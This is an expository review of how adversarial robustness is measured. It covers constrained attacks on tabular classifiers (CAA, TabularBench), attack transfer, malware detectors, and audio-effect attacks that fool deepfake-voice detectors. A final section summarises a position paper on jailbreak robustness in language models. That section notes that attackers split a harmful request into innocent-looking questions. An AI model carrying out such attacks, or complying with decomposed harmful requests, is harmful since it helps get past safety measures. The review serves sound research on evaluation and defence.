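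### Tables: an attack that obeys the rules

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) describe four kinds of rule for a table row. Some columns can't change, such as those a lender fills in. Others have upper and lower limits, or accept only whole numbers or fixed categories. Rules can also link columns. In a dataset of web addresses, for example, the hostname can't be longer than the whole address. The allowed changes are then

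Δ(x) = { δ : ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε and x + δ obeys every rule }

The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) starts with CAPGD, a version of APGD that maximises

classification loss − sum of the penalties for broken rules

The penalty for a rule is zero when a row obeys it and grows with the size of the violation. If a step produces a 30-character hostname in a 25-character address, the penalty could be 5, and its gradient moves the two lengths back toward values that obey the rule. After each step, CAPGD also recalculates any column that the others determine, such as a total.

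When CAPGD fails on a row, CAA runs a genetic algorithm called MOEVA. It combines and mutates a population of altered rows, selecting for those that fool the classifier, stay close to the original and obey the rules. An output that breaks a rule counts as a failed attack.

On a dataset of botnet traffic with 360 rules, the gradient attack left the accuracy of all five neural networks unchanged. With 100 generations, MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero but left RLN's at 94.0%, so an evaluator who stopped there would have called RLN robust. With 1,000 generations, RLN's accuracy also fell to zero.

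### TabularBench

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) built *TabularBench*, a public leaderboard of more than 200 evaluations based on CAA. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, first for standard training and then for adversarial training.

| Network | Botnet traffic | Credit scoring | Phishing addresses | Intensive-care survival | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
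| TabTransformer | 95.3 / 95.3 | 7.9 / 70.3 | 8.9 / 56.7 | 45.9 / 65.1 | 94.0 / 95.0 |
| RLN | 94.1 / 97.1 | 0.0 / 63.0 | 10.8 / 56.2 | 60.9 / 66.6 | 94.0 / 96.0 |
| VIME | 40.8 / 94.0 | 2.4 / 10.4 | 49.5 / 69.8 | 50.3 / 52.1 | 95.0 / 92.0 |
| STG | 95.3 / 95.1 | 53.6 / 12.1 | 58.0 / 90.0 | 50.3 / 45.2 | 93.0 / 93.0 |
| TabNet | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 91.8 | 5.3 / 58.4 | 97.0 / 99.0 |

(The 50.3 for STG on intensive-care data is probably a copying error, since the same team's paper on CAA gives 63.8.)

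Accuracy on unaltered rows predicts robust accuracy poorly. On credit scoring, the five networks with standard training are all between 66% and 70% accurate without an attack, but their robust accuracy ranges from zero to 53.6%. Adversarial training usually helps, but not in every case, contrary to what Simonetto and colleagues claim. It cut STG's robust accuracy on credit scoring by more than 40 percentage points.

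The scores cover only the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or rejected loans. A model that labelled every address as phishing would therefore score 100%, so readers also need the false-alarm rate. Adversarial training raised TabNet's accuracy on unaltered intensive-care rows from 79.8% to 98.4% but lowered it on credit scoring from 67.4% to zero, which suggests that the training pushed the network towards giving a single answer on each dataset.

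Unconstrained attacks are a poor substitute for the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA). Among networks with standard training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to unconstrained attacks and robustness to constrained ones. TabularBench measures distance only in ℓ2, so its main scores don't show how a model handles several attack families.

### Transfer between tabular models

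*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested attack transfer among nine models. Two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, are pretrained networks that read labelled rows as context at prediction time, so they need no training on the new task. The table gives accuracy in percent on credit scoring. VIME was the best surrogate for all four targets.

| Target | No attack | Direct CAA | Transfer from VIME |
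|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 6.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.1 | 8.8 |

A transferred attack shouldn't beat a direct one, so the random forest's 27.5% accuracy under direct attack was far too high. CAA can use only its genetic search on random forests and XGBoost, because they are built from decision trees, which have no useful gradients. The attack on VIME, a neural network, could use gradients, and its adversarial examples transferred to the random forest. Evaluations of tree models should therefore include attacks transferred from a neural network.

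Attacks transferred much less well between some other pairs of models. STG kept 62.1% accuracy on adversarial examples made against VIME, close to its 66.0% without an attack. On phishing addresses, TabPFNv2 kept 90.0% accuracy on examples made against VIME, compared with about 25% when attacked directly.

Published transfer rates may use a different denominator. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) defines the rate over only the examples that fooled the surrogate. If an attack fools the surrogate on 40 of 100 rows, and 30 of those also fool the target, the rate is 75%, not the 30% it would be over all 100 rows.

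### Malware: features or working programs

A malware detector usually converts a file into numeric features, such as which system functions the file imports and how often each byte value occurs. A feature-space test changes those numbers directly. A problem-space test changes the program, checks that it still runs and behaves as before, and then recalculates the features. Programs that no longer work count as failed attacks.

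The feature-space test is easier to run, but, as with malicious PDF files, a budget on feature changes can include files that nobody could build and exclude ones that work, so the score can understate or overstate the detector's robustness. Rules about how features relate exclude only some of the impossible files, because a row of features can satisfy every listed rule and still match no program.

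TabularBench's malware results come from a feature-space test with 24,222 features and seven rules. Simonetto and colleagues called the networks "completely robust" and left them out of their later experiments on defences. That conclusion is premature because the search may have missed adversarial examples. They describe this dataset as hard to attack, since most of the features appear in each rule. RLN's score of 94% on botnet traffic looked just as good until a longer search reduced it to zero.

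### Audio: detecting synthetic voices

*Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) tests twelve detectors of computer-generated speech on five datasets. Six detectors take the raw waveform, and six take a spectrogram, an image of the sound's frequencies over time. The score is AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real recording. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower score means the detector ranks the real recording as more suspicious more often than not.

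| Attack | Waveform detectors | Spectrogram detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Pitch shift | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Median filter | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Random noise | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Fewer bits per sample | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| PGD | 0.09 | about 0.35 |

Spectrogram detectors did better on unaltered recordings, but ordinary audio effects reduced their performance to chance or below. An attacker may therefore not need gradients.

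The results don't show that the attacks were inaudible. Uddin and colleagues judged sound quality with two numerical measures instead of listeners, and for six of the eight attack types they measured it only at the mildest setting they tried. For example, they measured quality for a pitch shift of one semitone, but they also used shifts of twelve semitones, an octave.

Each of these scores is for a single attack, not a union of attacks. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) instead describe a system that searches for sequences of compression, noise, echo and simulated internet calls that fool a detector while keeping the speech clear. They report that some sequences reliably changed the verdict of the detector sold by their company, Resemble AI.

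Evidence on transfer is more limited here. *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks transferred well between detector architectures. Uddin and colleagues note that the field lacks standardised evaluation, which makes it hard to tell which detectors are more robust.

### When there is no label to check

In the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that robustness is harder to measure for large language models than for classifiers. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so an evaluator can compare its output with the correct one. A language model writes free text, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often ask another language model to judge the output, but many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful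 attack, even if it is harmless.

Searching for attacks is also harder on language models than on image classifiers. An image attack has a loss to maximise and a small region to search, while an attacker trying to get harmful text from a language model can write anything. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks than automated methods do.

Rando and colleagues also consider progress slow on the simpler problem of robustness to small ℓp perturbations. After a decade of work, they write, it remains "largely unsolved", and many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. They see little hope for vaguer problems if researchers can't solve a carefully defined one. RobustBench supports both parts of this argument. Its best CIFAR-10 model still fails on more than a quarter of the images, but researchers can measure that failure and the 30-point gain that preceded it.

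Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their view:

- Researchers may have chosen harder problems because those are the real ones, and small perturbations were always a simplified stand-in.
- Preventing harmful output could be easier than classifying correctly, because the model only has to avoid certain content in every context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.
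- Newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved.

The contrast between classifiers and language models is less sharp than the argument implies. When an attack changes a classifier's label, the change counts as an error only if the correct label stayed the same, and the text studies needed hundreds of people to check that. Software can check the result of some attacks on language models, such as whether an assistant sent an email it shouldn't have. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this exception and recommend that researchers who want to advance scientific understanding work on narrow, formally defined problems.
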